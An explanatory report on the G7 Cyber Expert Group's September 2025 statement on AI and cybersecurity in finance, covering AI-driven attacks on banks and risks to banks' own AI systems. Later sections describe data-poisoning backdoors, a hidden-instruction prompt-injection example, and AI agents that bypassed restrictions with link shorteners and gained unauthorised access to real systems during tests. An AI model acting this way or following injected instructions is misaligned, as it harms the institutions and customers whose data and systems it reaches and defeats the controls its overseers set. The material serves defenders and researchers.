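# The G7 Cyber Expert Group statement on AI and cybersecurity in the financial sector (September 2025)

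## What is the G7 Cyber Expert Group, and what did it publish?

The G7 Cyber Expert Group (CEG) is a standing group of officials who work on cybersecurity in finance for the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7 countries, seven large advanced economies. In September 2025, the CEG issued *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2025; hereafter "the statement"), a five-page paper on how AI can strengthen or weaken the security of banks, insurers, payment firms, exchanges and similar firms (together, "financial institutions"). The statement is general and not binding. It matters mainly because the CEG members that agreed on it are financial authorities, meaning finance ministries, central banks, and bank and market supervisors, which together write and enforce the rules for a large part of the world's financial system.

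### The finance track and its cyber group

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union takes part in its work. The G7 has no founding treaty, legislature or permanent staff, and its presidency passes to another country each year. Its finance ministers and central bank governors meet several times a year, separately from the leaders' summits, in what officials call the finance track. They usually produce a communiqué, an agreed text in which they take positions and assign tasks. The Cyber Expert Group (CEG) is one of the bodies that receive these tasks and report back.

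According to *G7 Cyber Expert Group* by the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, the CEG began in 2015 under Germany's G7 presidency, and the US Treasury and the Bank of England have chaired it and run its secretariat ever since, even as the presidency rotates. The group meets about five times a year, regularly talks with the financial industry, and has a permanent mandate. The permanent mandate seems to be fairly new, because in November 2021 the US Treasury Secretary was still endorsing "a renewal" of the mandate, according to the US Treasury's *Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen's Virtual Meeting* (2021).

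Officials have said much the same thing from the start about why the group exists, which is that attacks on finance cross borders while national authorities are confined to their own countries. "Sovereign borders do not contain these threats," said Sarah Bloom Raskin, then Deputy Secretary of the US Treasury and co-chair of the CEG, in a release that Finextra's *US Treasury and Fed wlecome G-7 agreement on cybersecurity fundamentals* reproduced in October 2016. The US broadcaster VOA linked the group's first guidelines, published that month, to a series of thefts through SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to send each other payment instructions. In the worst of these, in February 2016, thieves took $81 million from the account of Bangladesh's central bank at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The theft may explain the urgency behind the guidelines, but it doesn't explain why the CEG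 was created, since the group was already some months old.

Several authorities represent each country. Germany's are the Bundesbank, the finance ministry and the financial supervisor BaFin. Official descriptions differ on which European body belongs alongside the seven countries. The British press release *G7 Cyber Expert Group recommends action to combat financial sector risks* lists the European Central Bank, while the US Treasury's nearly identical *G7 Cyber Expert Group Recommends Action to Combat Financial Sector Risks* (2024) lists the European Union. Around the time of the statement, the co-chairs were Cory Wilson, a Deputy Assistant Secretary at the US Treasury, and Duncan Mackinnon, the Bank of England's Executive Director for Supervisory Risk.

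### What the group produces

The CEG is best known for the Fundamental Elements, a series of short, non-binding papers on managing cyber risk in finance. The first, which the ministers and governors endorsed on 7 October 2016, set out eight building blocks for a cybersecurity strategy. The Bundesbank's *G7 countries endorse fundamental elements of cybersecurity* presented it as a response to the need for minimum standards across the sector. Later papers covered narrower subjects.

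| Year | Subject of the Fundamental Elements paper |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Cybersecurity in the financial sector generally |
| 2017 | How to assess whether an institution's cybersecurity works |
| 2018 | Threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate real attackers; cyber risk from suppliers ("third parties") |
| 2020 | Programmes of cyber exercises |
| 2022 | Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays; a revision of the paper on suppliers |
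| 2025 | Collective response to and recovery from cyber incidents |

The 2022 revision is directly relevant to AI. Institutions had come to rely on outside providers for central functions, so the CEG added recommendations on monitoring the supply chain, identifying suppliers whose failure would harm the whole system, and addressing concentration, as the US Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group Releases New Reports on Ransomware and Third-Party Risk* explains. The newest paper, on collective response, came about three months after the AI statement.

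The CEG also issues various one-off texts outside the series, including the AI statement. In 2021, for example, ten authorities from six G7 jurisdictions proposed a common way of classifying IT incidents, so that a bank reporting the same attack to several regulators could describe it in the same terms. The finance track had asked for this at Chantilly in July 2019, according to *The G7 Cyber Expert Group (CEG) has published an Occasional Paper* (2021) by CONSOB, Italy's market supervisor.

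The group also runs joint exercises. In April 2024, 23 financial authorities and some private firms worked through a simulated large-scale cyberattack on financial firms and market infrastructure in every G7 jurisdiction. According to the ECB's *G7 Cyber Expert Group conducts cross-border coordination exercise in the financial sector* (2024), the aim was to practise communication and coordination between authorities. Greco and Marconi, in *Technological Innovation and Cybersecurity*, a commentary for the Italian institute IAI, write that the group holds incident-response exercises every year and a larger cross-border simulation every four years. However, the next cross-border exercise took place after only two years, in May 2026.

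### The road to the statement

In their May 2024 communiqué from Stresa, Italy, the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors (2024) named AI and quantum computing as technologies that bring opportunities but also challenges "not yet fully understood". In the same paragraph, they asked the CEG to do more to prepare the financial sector for cyber threats. They did not request a paper on AI, but the CEG published on quantum computing in September 2024 and on AI in September 2025.

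In March 2024 the US Treasury, which co-chairs the CEG, published a report on AI-specific cybersecurity risks in financial services, as President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had required. The report warned of a widening gap between large institutions, which can build and defend their own AI systems, and small ones, which mostly cannot. The CEG statement raises the same concern, saying that institutions without AI expertise "may be disproportionately vulnerable". It is unclear whether the Treasury report influenced the statement, which does not list it among its eleven references.

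In October 2024 the ministers and governors announced a panel of experts on AI and economic policy at their meeting in Washington. The G7 (2024) statement from that meeting lists the panel's subjects as the wider economy, the use of AI by governments, financial stability, workers' skills and the environment. The ministers dealt with cybersecurity in a separate passage on the CEG, so the division of labour looks deliberate. The communiqué from their May 2025 meeting in Banff, Canada, again had a section on AI (CMS, *G7 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors' Communiqué*, 2025), and the CEG's statement on AI and cybersecurity followed in September.

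### The document, its date and its neighbour

The statement's heading gives the date only as "September 2025". Each page is marked TLP:CLEAR. TLP stands for Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that security specialists use to tell recipients how widely they may share a document. The strictest label, RED, restricts the contents to the people who received them directly, while CLEAR allows anyone to publish or forward the text. The label does not affect the statement's legal weight.

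The exact release date is uncertain. Digital Policy Alert's *G7 Cyber Expert Group issued statement on Artificial Intelligence and cybersecurity*, an entry in an unofficial tracker of digital regulation, gives 21 September, which was a Sunday. The statement was public by 25 September, when the American Bankers Association reported on it in ABA Banking Journal's *G7 group issues document on AI benefits, risks to financial system* (2025). Any October or November date attached to the statement comes from a later national notice. The British finance ministry put the text on its website on 6 October, the date on HM Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group Statement on AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), and France's central bank announced it on 17 November in Banque de France's *Déclaration relative à l'intelligence artificielle et à la cybersécurité* (2025).

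A more serious mistake is to confuse the 2025 statement with the CEG's statement of 25 September 2024, which was about quantum computing. The group warned then that quantum computers able to break widely used encryption could arrive within a decade, and that attackers can already intercept encrypted data and keep it to read later. It advised financial authorities and institutions to learn about the problem, assess their own exposure and draw up a plan. The two statements are easy to confuse because both appeared in late September, and because Todd Conklin, the co-chair at the time, mentioned "Cloud, AI, and Quantum" together in the 2024 US press release.

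### What standing it has

The G7 Cyber Expert Group (CEG) writes on the first page that its statement "does not set guidance or regulatory expectations". The stated aim is to raise awareness and outline points for institutions and authorities to consider. The G7 made stronger claims for two earlier papers. Its ministers and governors (2017) also called the second Fundamental Elements paper legally non-binding, but they added that it gave "a clear G-7 view" of effective practice. They described the 2024 quantum statement as guidance. The CEG does not explain why it claims less for the AI statement. One reason may be that the EU already had a binding AI law and the United States had nothing comparable, so a text without expectations was easier for everyone to accept.

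The CEG has no power to make binding rules, so a bank that ignores the statement breaks no rule. An examiner who wants the bank to change something has to find the authority elsewhere, such as in a law or a supervisor's rule. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, for example, has applied to financial firms since January 2025, and authorities can penalise firms that fail in the duties it creates. A supervisor's rules work similarly, within the powers that the law gives the supervisor.

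A text of this kind can have a slower, less direct effect. The officials who wrote it work for ministries and supervisors that do have powers, and they may use its ideas there, as happened with the CEG's paper on threat-led penetration testing. The legislators behind the Digital Operational Resilience Act cited that paper as a relevant international standard, and the Act now requires institutions selected by authorities to undergo such tests at least every three years. Shared wording also helps a bank that answers to supervisors in several countries, because they are more likely to ask it the same question.

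National authorities can also describe the statement in stronger terms than it uses. The CEG wrote that institutions "may consider" a set of questions, but the Banque de France said in its press release that the document *recommande* (recommends) building AI risks into existing frameworks and tightening data governance. A French bank that read only the press release could reasonably have taken the text for firmer advice than it is.

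The CEG also asks readers to read the statement alongside the Fundamental Elements, which partly makes up for its brevity. For instance, its single bullet point on dependence on AI suppliers builds on a 2022 paper that is entirely about suppliers. The older papers are no more binding than the new one, but they contain more practical detail.

### Terms and layout

The CEG singles out two kinds of AI without defining them. Generative AI, such as a chatbot, produces text, code, images, audio or video. Agentic AI carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The statement does not use the term "frontier AI", which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but financial authorities now use it often. Britain's market supervisor (the FCA), the Bank of England and HM Treasury have since jointly told firms that the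 cyber abilities of current frontier models already exceed those of a skilled practitioner.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, an exploit is a working way to use that flaw in an attack, and a patch is an update that fixes it. An institution is exposed from the moment someone has an exploit until it installs the patch, and much of the argument about AI and cybersecurity is about how long that period lasts.

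The five-page statement opens with a page on its purpose and status. It then lists five ways AI can help defenders, three ways it can help attackers, and three ways attackers can turn an institution's own AI systems against it. Next, the CEG discusses what this means for supervision and for the sector as a whole, including many institutions' dependence on the same few AI suppliers. The CEG then asks institutions seven questions, makes four suggestions to authorities, and closes with next steps and references. Most entries are a sentence or two long. The CEG gives no figures, describes no incidents and does not rank the dangers.

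## How does AI help attackers and defenders of banks?

Several AI abilities appear in both of the G7 Cyber Expert Group's lists, one of defensive uses and the other of threats that AI amplifies. For example, both attackers and defenders can use a program that finds flaws in a bank's software.

### Spotting intruders and fraud

Anomaly detection starts from a record of normal activity, such as when staff log in, which computers exchange data and how much data leaves the network. A model learns these patterns and scores each new event by how far it departs from them. A bank can use the score to trigger an automatic response. The CEG gives the example of a web application firewall, which filters requests to a website and can block unusual ones.

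Older filters compare traffic with a list of known attacks, so they miss new ones. They also miss intruders who log in with stolen passwords, and such intruders are common. In data from the security company CrowdStrike, the vast majority of detected attacks involved no malicious software, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

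Attacks are hard to detect mainly because they are rare. Suppose a bank logs ten million events a day and ten are hostile. A model that wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless events will raise about 10,000 false alarms a day and catch at most ten hostile events.

The best measurement from finance concerns payment crime. *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* is a report on Project Hertha by the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks. The Hub ran the project with the Bank of England. Money launderers move funds through accounts at several banks, and each bank sees only its own part of the chain, while the payment system's operator sees the transfers between all of them. The project tested whether warnings from the operator would help banks find more criminal accounts.

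No suitable real data existed, so the team trained generative models on anonymised bank records to produce 1.8 million artificial accounts at eight artificial banks, with 308 million transactions over one year. It then added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. About 1% of the accounts in the training data were criminal, and in the main comparison each detection system flagged the 1% of accounts it rated riskiest.

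Banks working alone found 44% of the criminal accounts, and the payment operator alone found 39%. With the operator's warnings, banks found 12% more criminal accounts than without them, which would raise 44% to about 49%. The gain was 26% for types of scheme that the team had kept out of the training data. The systems flagged roughly as many accounts as there were criminal ones, so at 44%, more than half of the flagged customers were innocent.

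Hertha's data could be used to test whether a view of the whole network adds anything to a single bank's view. Estimating how much crime a real bank would catch was not possible, because experts had designed the schemes, the simulated criminals could not react to the detectors, and there were no business accounts. The BIS Innovation Hub reported larger gains from an earlier project, Aurora: up to three times more laundering detected and up to 80% fewer false alarms. However, Aurora was compared with isolated banks applying fixed rules, which is probably an easier baseline to beat.

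Hertha also found that "unsupervised" algorithms, which look for unusual accounts without having seen past crimes, were far less effective than models trained on confirmed cases. This is a reason for caution about anomaly detection in general. A bank that wants good detection therefore needs a steady supply of investigated cases, and small banks have fewer of those.

The CEG also expects AI to detect deepfakes, which are fabricated images, video or voices of real or invented people. Criminals use them to pass "know your customer" checks, in which a bank verifies the identity of someone opening an account. Detectors look for traces of the generating software, such as lip movements that don't quite match the sound. A detector trained on the output of one generator may fail on that of a newer one, so banks also need evidence that doesn't depend on the image, such as a call to a number already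 on file.

### Helping analysts and watching suppliers

A bank's security operations centre is the team that watches its alerts and decides which ones matter. Generative AI can collect the log entries that belong to one incident, summarise them and suggest a response. This could save analysts time. Adrian and colleagues cite CrowdStrike data in which attackers in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move from the first computer they entered to others on the network, 65% less than a year before. An analyst who spends 20 minutes reading logs has used up most of that time. However, an AI summary may read well and still leave out the most important log entry.

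The CEG envisions monitoring suppliers with tools that analyse financial indicators and public data. Such a tool could warn a bank that a supplier is running out of money or has disclosed a breach. It would be much less likely to detect an intruder hidden in the supplier's software, because nothing about the intrusion would be public yet. The CEG offers no measurements for either use.

### Phishing, impersonation and malware

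Phishing messages trick people into revealing a password or making a payment. Criminals used to have to choose between sending one crude message to thousands of people and researching a single valuable target to write something convincing. Generative AI largely removes this trade-off because a model can write a personal message for every target and imitate the voice of the target's boss.

The FBI's *Internet Crime Report 2024*, published in April 2025, recorded about $2.8 billion in losses from business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks for a payment. AI makes this crime easier, but the total includes cases with and without AI, so it does not show how much AI has added to the losses.

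Figures that mention AI come mostly from companies that sell cybersecurity. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that intrusions with a human operator at the keyboard rose 43% at financial institutions worldwide over two years. It also said that groups linked to North Korea stole billions of dollars in digital assets in 2025 while using AI for deception. In CrowdStrike data cited in the IMF note, activity by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% between 2024 and 2025. Some of that rise may come from existing attackers adopting AI, or from CrowdStrike getting better at recognising its use, so the figure does not mean that attacks rose 89%.

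The CEG is most tentative about malware (malicious software), saying only that AI "may be able to" write malware that keeps changing to avoid detection. Virus writers have used programs that alter their own code since the 1990s, because security software often recognises malware by its exact form. A language model could make the alterations more varied and help less skilled criminals produce them. Still, if most intruders now enter through legitimate accounts and use no malware, this is probably a smaller threat to banks than impersonation.

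### Finding and exploiting flaws

The most outdated part of the 2025 statement is its wording on exploits. The CEG wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, could help attackers search networks and software faster, which "could lead to increased effectiveness of attacks". It also said AI can help defenders detect flaws and decide which to patch first. A bank might rank a flaw by how much damage it allows, whether the affected system can be reached from the internet and whether attackers already use it.

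On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities. Adrian and colleagues summarise the company's results. Mythos Preview scored 84% on a test of writing exploits for the Firefox browser, compared with 15.2% for the previous best model. In Anthropic's internal testing, it found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for these abilities. It wrote that they "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". If so, other developers can expect similar abilities in their own models, whether or not they want them.

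Anthropic gave selected organisations, including large technology and financial firms, access to the model through Project Glasswing so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Other organisations also benefit when the partners repair widely used software. But an institution outside the programme cannot use the model to examine its own private systems, and the IMF note warns that access may stay concentrated in a few countries and firms. The defenders' head start was also limited because OpenAI announced competing cybersecurity models shortly afterwards.

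In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. This matters for banks because they usually have a backlog of publicly known flaws that they have not yet patched. A model that writes exploits makes that backlog more dangerous even if it adds no new flaws to it.

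AI's hacking abilities have grown quickly in tests on simulated company networks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute's "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date", published on 1 December, reported that the two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened network with no deliberately planted way in. Both succeeded in every completed run without human help, and the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

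The test conditions favoured the models: the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. A bank has staff and software watching for intruders, so a model that is easily detected might not get far. Even so, the phrase "could lead to increased effectiveness" is now too weak. The best models can carry out a long attack on a well-built network by themselves, though it is still uncertain how well they would do against active defenders.

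Attackers are also exploiting flaws sooner in the real world, though it is hard to say how much of this is due to AI. In more than 70% of reported cases in 2026, software providers had "almost no time" to patch a flaw before attackers exploited it, according to the IMF blog post *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026). In 2021 the share was less than half as large, and providers usually had nearly 300 days. The 2026 share was 20 percentage points higher than the previous year's, according to the Swedish news report *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026).

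The IMF figure covers software in general, not just software at banks. It measures how long providers had to fix a flaw, rather than how long banks took to install the fix. It also appears to count only flaws that attackers exploited. A similar measure in the June IMF note is limited in this way, and shows the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of public disclosure. The note's chart goes back to 2018, and the time to exploitation was already shrinking before Mythos Preview existed, so AI cannot be the whole explanation.

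### The attacks on South Korean financial firms

A series of data thefts at South Korean financial firms began to come to light on 30 September 2026. By 5 November, the country's Financial Services Commission had counted 40 leaks at 37 firms, according to The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026). The thieves also took about 1 billion won ($745,000) from some smaller brokerages, insurers and online businesses, but did not take customers' own money.

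Early on, President Lee Jae Myung said that "signs have emerged" of AI agents in at least some of the attacks (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). A week later, the commission still called the AI-driven attacks "suspected" (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The November count covers many more firms, but the newspaper's report on it does not give the number of cases that involved AI.

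| Report in 2026 | Scale | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October, Smalley | At least 7 institutions, 68,000 people | Authorities think AI agents likely |
| 14 October, Park | 16 firms, about 100,000 records | Suspected |
| 5 November, The Korea Times | 37 firms, more than 470,000 records | Not given |

There is good evidence that an attacker used AI tools in at least part of the campaign. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) reports that investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese-developed tool for penetration testers that can automatically scan for flaws and plan a route of attack. CrowdStrike separately identified infrastructure behind the campaign (*Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, 2026). The company concluded that the attacker mainly ran ARTEX on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to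 *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). The attacker also used two other models in sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

The attacker's identity is much less certain. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker is probably a financially motivated Chinese speaker. The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026) repeats the company's finding that, in the AI sessions, the attacker asked for help with a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong province. But the attacker had first entered a birth date that would make them 19, and the whole CV may be invented. In early October, police had not yet decided whether they were looking for one person or a group.

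Accounts of the stolen data also conflict. Shinhan Bank said in October that the thieves had obtained the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers. In November the commission said the leaked data did not include names, national identification numbers or bank account numbers. The authorities issued a consumer alert on 6 October because of the risk of follow-up fraud, Jun (2026) reported in *Gov't issues consumer alert, launches monthlong effort to prevent fraud*.

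It is unclear how much of the work the AI did alone, or whether the attacker would have failed without it. The firms may have been fairly easy targets. The commission's chairman admitted that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas", and a review of 555 firms found security deficiencies at 130. AI may have helped more by letting the attacker try many firms in a short time than by making the attacks more sophisticated. The attacker did not need a restricted model like Mythos Preview, which suggests that limiting access to the strongest models would not have prevented this campaign.

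The indirect effects may have been larger than the theft. *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026) reports that demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, fell about 3% at the five largest banks between 30 September and 11 October, from 675.5 trillion to 655.4 trillion won. Such deposits rise and fall for many reasons, so the attacks shouldn't be blamed for the whole drop, but even a small part of it would be far more than the 1 billion won stolen.

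### Do the same tools favour attackers or defenders?

The argument that AI favors attackers rests mainly on speed. AI speeds up finding flaws and writing exploits, because software can do both. It speeds up patching less, because installing a patch at a bank also involves people, old systems and fear of breaking something. That fear is reasonable, since a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, including some at banks. Banks therefore test updates first and often install them only at set times.

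Suppose a bank needs 30 days to test and install a patch. If attackers have a working exploit 60 days after the patch is released, the bank will have installed it 30 days earlier. If they have one on the day of release, the bank is exposed for 30 days, even though it patches no more slowly. If they have one before the patch exists, the bank is also exposed while the supplier writes it. Sometimes the only way to avoid this exposure is to switch a system off, which is itself a serious disruption for a bank that processes payments. Morina (2026) reported in *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat* that security agencies urged organisations in October 2026 to update immediately or take systems offline.

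Adrian and colleagues add that AI can find flaws in old or specialised code that few human attackers can read. Finance has many systems that run on such code, and their obscurity used to give them some protection. They also point out that many institutions share the same software, so one exploit can work against all of them at about the same time.

Defenders have advantages too. A software company can use AI to examine its own source code before releasing a product, whereas an attacker often has only the finished product. Once the company repairs a flaw and its customers install the update, attackers can no longer use that flaw against them. Low costs help both sides. If a model can attack a hardened network for $168, a bank can afford to attack its own network every week and repair the flaws it finds. An attacker who gets in must also avoid being noticed, which the December test did not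 require.

Banks can also limit the damage from undiscovered flaws. They can divide their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest, and practise rebuilding systems from scratch. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in October that banks could no longer assume their defences would hold against AI-driven attacks, according to Colliander. The Bank of England is working with banks on recovery plans. Colliander also reports that Sweden's financial supervisor surveyed 50 firms in May and found shortcomings in their plans for continuity, crises and recovery.

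AI probably favours attackers for now, because it has sped up writing exploits more than installing patches. A large bank with early access to strong models, its own engineers and a quick patching process may still end up safer than before. But a small bank that waits for its suppliers and updates once a month has much the same defences as in 2025, while its attackers are better equipped.

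## How can a bank's own AI systems become a weakness?

A bank that uses AI to detect fraud or answer customers gives attackers a new target. The CEG lists three such dangers: data poisoning, data leaks and prompt injection. They arise from the way AI systems learn from data and process text, so ordinary software patches do little against them.

### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means corrupting the data that an AI system learns from or relies on so that it misbehaves. Suppose a bank retrains its fraud detector every month and treats any undisputed payment as legitimate. A criminal who controls the accounts at both ends can send hundreds of small payments that follow the pattern of a planned theft. Nobody disputes them, so the detector learns to classify the pattern as legitimate, and the criminal then uses the same pattern to steal.

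The CEG also warns that poisoned data can create a hidden vulnerability for attackers to use later. Researchers call this a backdoor. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, so routine tests can easily miss the backdoor.

Language models are exposed to poisoning because they learn from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier research assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would make the largest models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that a model adjusts as it learns).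 They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this barely weakened the attack. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. At the 0.1% share in earlier work, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

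The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. The researchers taught an existing model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. This may matter more to banks, which are much more likely to fine-tune a model than to train one from scratch. A bank's fine-tuning examples may also come from contractors or customer messages, which outsiders can influence.

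A large training set therefore does not protect a model by itself. However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training would survive later safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. It is still unclear whether a few hundred web pages could make a commercial model do something more useful to a thief, such as approve a fraudulent payment.

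### Data leaks

A bank can leak data without being attacked. When an employee pastes a customer's loan file into a public chatbot for a summary, the text goes to a company that may have no contract with the bank. If that company keeps a copy, anyone who breaks into its systems or the employee's account can read the file. If the company also trains models on users' conversations, a later model may memorise parts of the file and reproduce them for a stranger who asks in the right way. The CEG mentions both accidental disclosure and deliberate extraction.

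A bank can block public AI tools and offer staff an approved one, under a contract that forbids the supplier from training models on the bank's data. Blocking alone may not work, because staff can use their own phones.

The CEG's entry covers only public tools, but an internal assistant can leak data too. If it can search all of a bank's files, an employee might ask an innocent question and receive details of a confidential merger. The bank can prevent this by letting the assistant search only files that the employee is allowed to open.

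### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means getting an AI system to follow an attacker's instructions hidden in the text it reads. The CEG instead writes that attackers can "exploit system prompts", which are the operator's standing instructions to the model, such as "answer only questions about mortgages". This description best fits a user who types messages to a chatbot to make it override or reveal those instructions. Attackers more commonly put hostile text in an email, web page or file, which is probably more dangerous for a bank because they need no access to the AI system.

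A bank might use an AI assistant to read customers' emails, look up their accounts and draft replies. An attacker could send an ordinary complaint that also contains, in white text on a white background, an instruction to include another customer's balance in the reply. The bank's software combines the system prompt and the email into one text for the model, which may then follow the hidden instruction using the access the bank gave it. AI security tools have the same weakness. An intruder could type an instruction into a login field, knowing that an AI system will later summarise the login records for the bank's analysts.

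The clearest official explanation of prompt injection came three months after the CEG's statement, in a blog post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* compares the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field on a web page. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by telling the database which part of a request is a command and which part is data. A language model has no such division. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text before it, whoever wrote it.

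For this reason, David C thinks there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Developers can make it less likely by marking outside text as data and training models to prioritize the operator's instructions. Filters that block known phrases are weaker, because an attacker can always reword the instruction.

The post's main advice is to assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker and to limit the damage with ordinary software. One rule is that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's access rights. The assistant in the example could then look up only the sender's own accounts. But restrictions like this can make an agent much less useful, because its usefulness comes largely from reading outside material and acting on it. According to the cybersecurity news site The Record, a proponent of one such solution acknowledged that it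 would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if a bank can't accept the remaining risk.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

The CEG writes that the growing complexity and autonomy of AI systems bring "novel cybersecurity risks", but each of its three examples involves either an attacker or a careless user. It gives no example of an agent breaking a rule on its own while doing a legitimate task. It comes closest when it says that poorly trained or governed models "may behave unpredictably".

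There is now good evidence that agents do this. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- used link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool that fetches web pages

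Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal. The link-shortening case may still be the most instructive for a bank, because banks rely on similar limits to contain their own agents. An agent that gets around a limit may also be hard to spot, since it uses an account the bank created for it.

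Other incidents were more serious. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other cases as severe. The search did not cover a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access. In 9 of that test's 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that several of its models had accessed the infrastructure of Hugging Face,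 a platform for sharing AI models, during testing (Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026)).

The models misbehaved in 9 of 43 tasks, but the testers had asked them to hack something and had switched off their usual cyber safeguards, so a bank shouldn't expect the same rate from its own agents. The October cases were milder but are more relevant to a bank, because Anthropic examined its internal use of Claude as well as its tests.

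Anthropic has since added a program that monitors its tests for attempts to escape. The program blocks each attempt before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A bank could put a similar check between its agents and its payment systems. For now, few financial firms give AI much freedom. In a 2026 survey, 5% of asset managers said they had given AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026).

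### Oversight, expertise and suppliers

The CEG names five concerns for supervisors: operational risk, human oversight, model risk, the supply chain and AI literacy. Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed systems, processes or people. Attacks on AI can add to it by causing outages, data breaches and fraud.

Human oversight can limit these losses if someone notices the problem early. But a reviewer who has approved 300 correct recommendations in a row may barely read the next one. A bank can check for this by inserting deliberate errors and counting how many the reviewer catches.

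Model risk includes failures that don't involve an attack on the model. For example, a fraud detector gets worse when criminals change their methods. Poisoning can cause a decline that looks much the same, so a bank that attributes every decline to the model's age could miss an attack.

An AI product's supply chain is hard for any bank to inspect because it may include code libraries, datasets and cloud services from many companies. The CEG warns that a compromised component can put a backdoor into a bank's defences.

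All of these problems are harder to manage without expertise, which helps explain why the CEG thinks institutions that lack it may suffer most. A small bank often buys a finished product and has nobody who can test it. If the seller promises to "stop" prompt injection, the bank may believe it, although David C warns buyers about that promise.

The CEG offers no evidence that small institutions are worse off, and some may not be, because they use little AI. Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's "significant" banks, most of them large, already use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times. A large bank may have hundreds of AI tools connected to its systems, while a small one may have only a single chatbot. The CEG is probably right about small institutions that adopt the same tools as large ones, but it is less likely to be right about those that hardly use AI.

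### Provider concentration

A failure at an AI supplier can harm even a bank that tests its own systems carefully. The CEG warns that a serious incident at a widely used AI provider could affect many institutions at once, a danger created by provider concentration.

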